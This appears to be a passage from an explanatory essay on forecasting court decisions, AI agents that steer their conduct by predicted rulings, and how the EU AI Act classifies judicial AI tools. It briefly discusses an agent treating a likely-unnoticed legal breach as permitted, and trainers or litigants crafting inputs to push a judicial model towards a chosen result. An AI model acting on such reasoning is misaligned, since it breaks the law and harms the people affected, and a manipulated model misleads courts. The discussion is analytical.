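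Chance that a court strikes the rule down = chance of a challenge × chance that the challenge succeeds

If 30 per cent of similar rules are challenged in court and 40 per cent of those fail, a new rule has a 12 per cent chance of failing in court. A model trained only on challenged rules would put that chance at 40 per cent, which could lead an agency to drop a rule that would probably have survived. Stiglitz's proposal to forecast federal appeals court decisions would help estimate how likely a challenged rule is to fail, since those courts hear many challenges to federal rules.

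Some researchers want AI agents to guide their conduct by forecasting how courts would rule. An agent's instructions can't cover every situation, but legal standards, such as a financial adviser's duty to act in the client's interest, apply even to situations nobody foresaw. The legal scholar John Nay tested whether language models understand that duty by asking them to predict how courts had ruled on alleged breaches. Accuracy was 27 per cent for the weakest model, 73 per cent for GPT-3 and 78 per cent for GPT-3.5, according to *Judge AI*.

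Those models are very old, and current ones would almost certainly score higher. But the rulings had already been issued, so memorization or data leakage may account for part of the score. Most of what an agent does will never reach a court, and the disputes that do are unusual.

An agent that goes ahead whenever a court would probably approve could break the law often, even if its forecasts are accurate. Among actions that a well-calibrated forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of being lawful, three in ten would be unlawful. The agent should forecast what a court would decide if it heard the case, ignoring the chance that nobody sues. Otherwise it would treat a breach that no one is likely to notice as permitted.

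### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include AI used by or for a judicial authority to help research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case. AI used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, is also high-risk. A tool that proposed an outcome to a judge would therefore be high-risk, but one that only anonymised judgments or managed a court's calendar would not.

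The Act's treatment of deviation alerts is less clear. It exempts some systems that detect departures from earlier decision-making patterns, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A yearly check of finished rulings might qualify. An alert that appears while the judge is still drafting probably would not, because its purpose is to influence the decision.

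A European version of the American disability model would probably also be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. An agency probably could not claim an exemption by arguing that the model only sorts the queue. The exemptions do not apply to systems that profile individuals, and scoring people by their health appears to be profiling.

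Forecasting tools for lawyers, insurers and litigation funders fall outside the judicial category because they do not assist a court. The same software could become high-risk if its maker sold it to courts for use in deciding cases. An agency's forecast of whether its own rule would survive a challenge would also fall outside the judicial category.

Koneracká (2025), in *The risks of machine learning models in judicial decision making*, argues that the Act's emphasis on human oversight is focused on the people who use a system, with too little attention to those who train it. Trainers know a model's weak spots, so they could design inputs that push it towards a particular result. A litigant who learned of those weaknesses could word a brief to do the same.

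Under the Act as adopted, the duties for these high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a court planning to buy such a tool needs to check which date applies.
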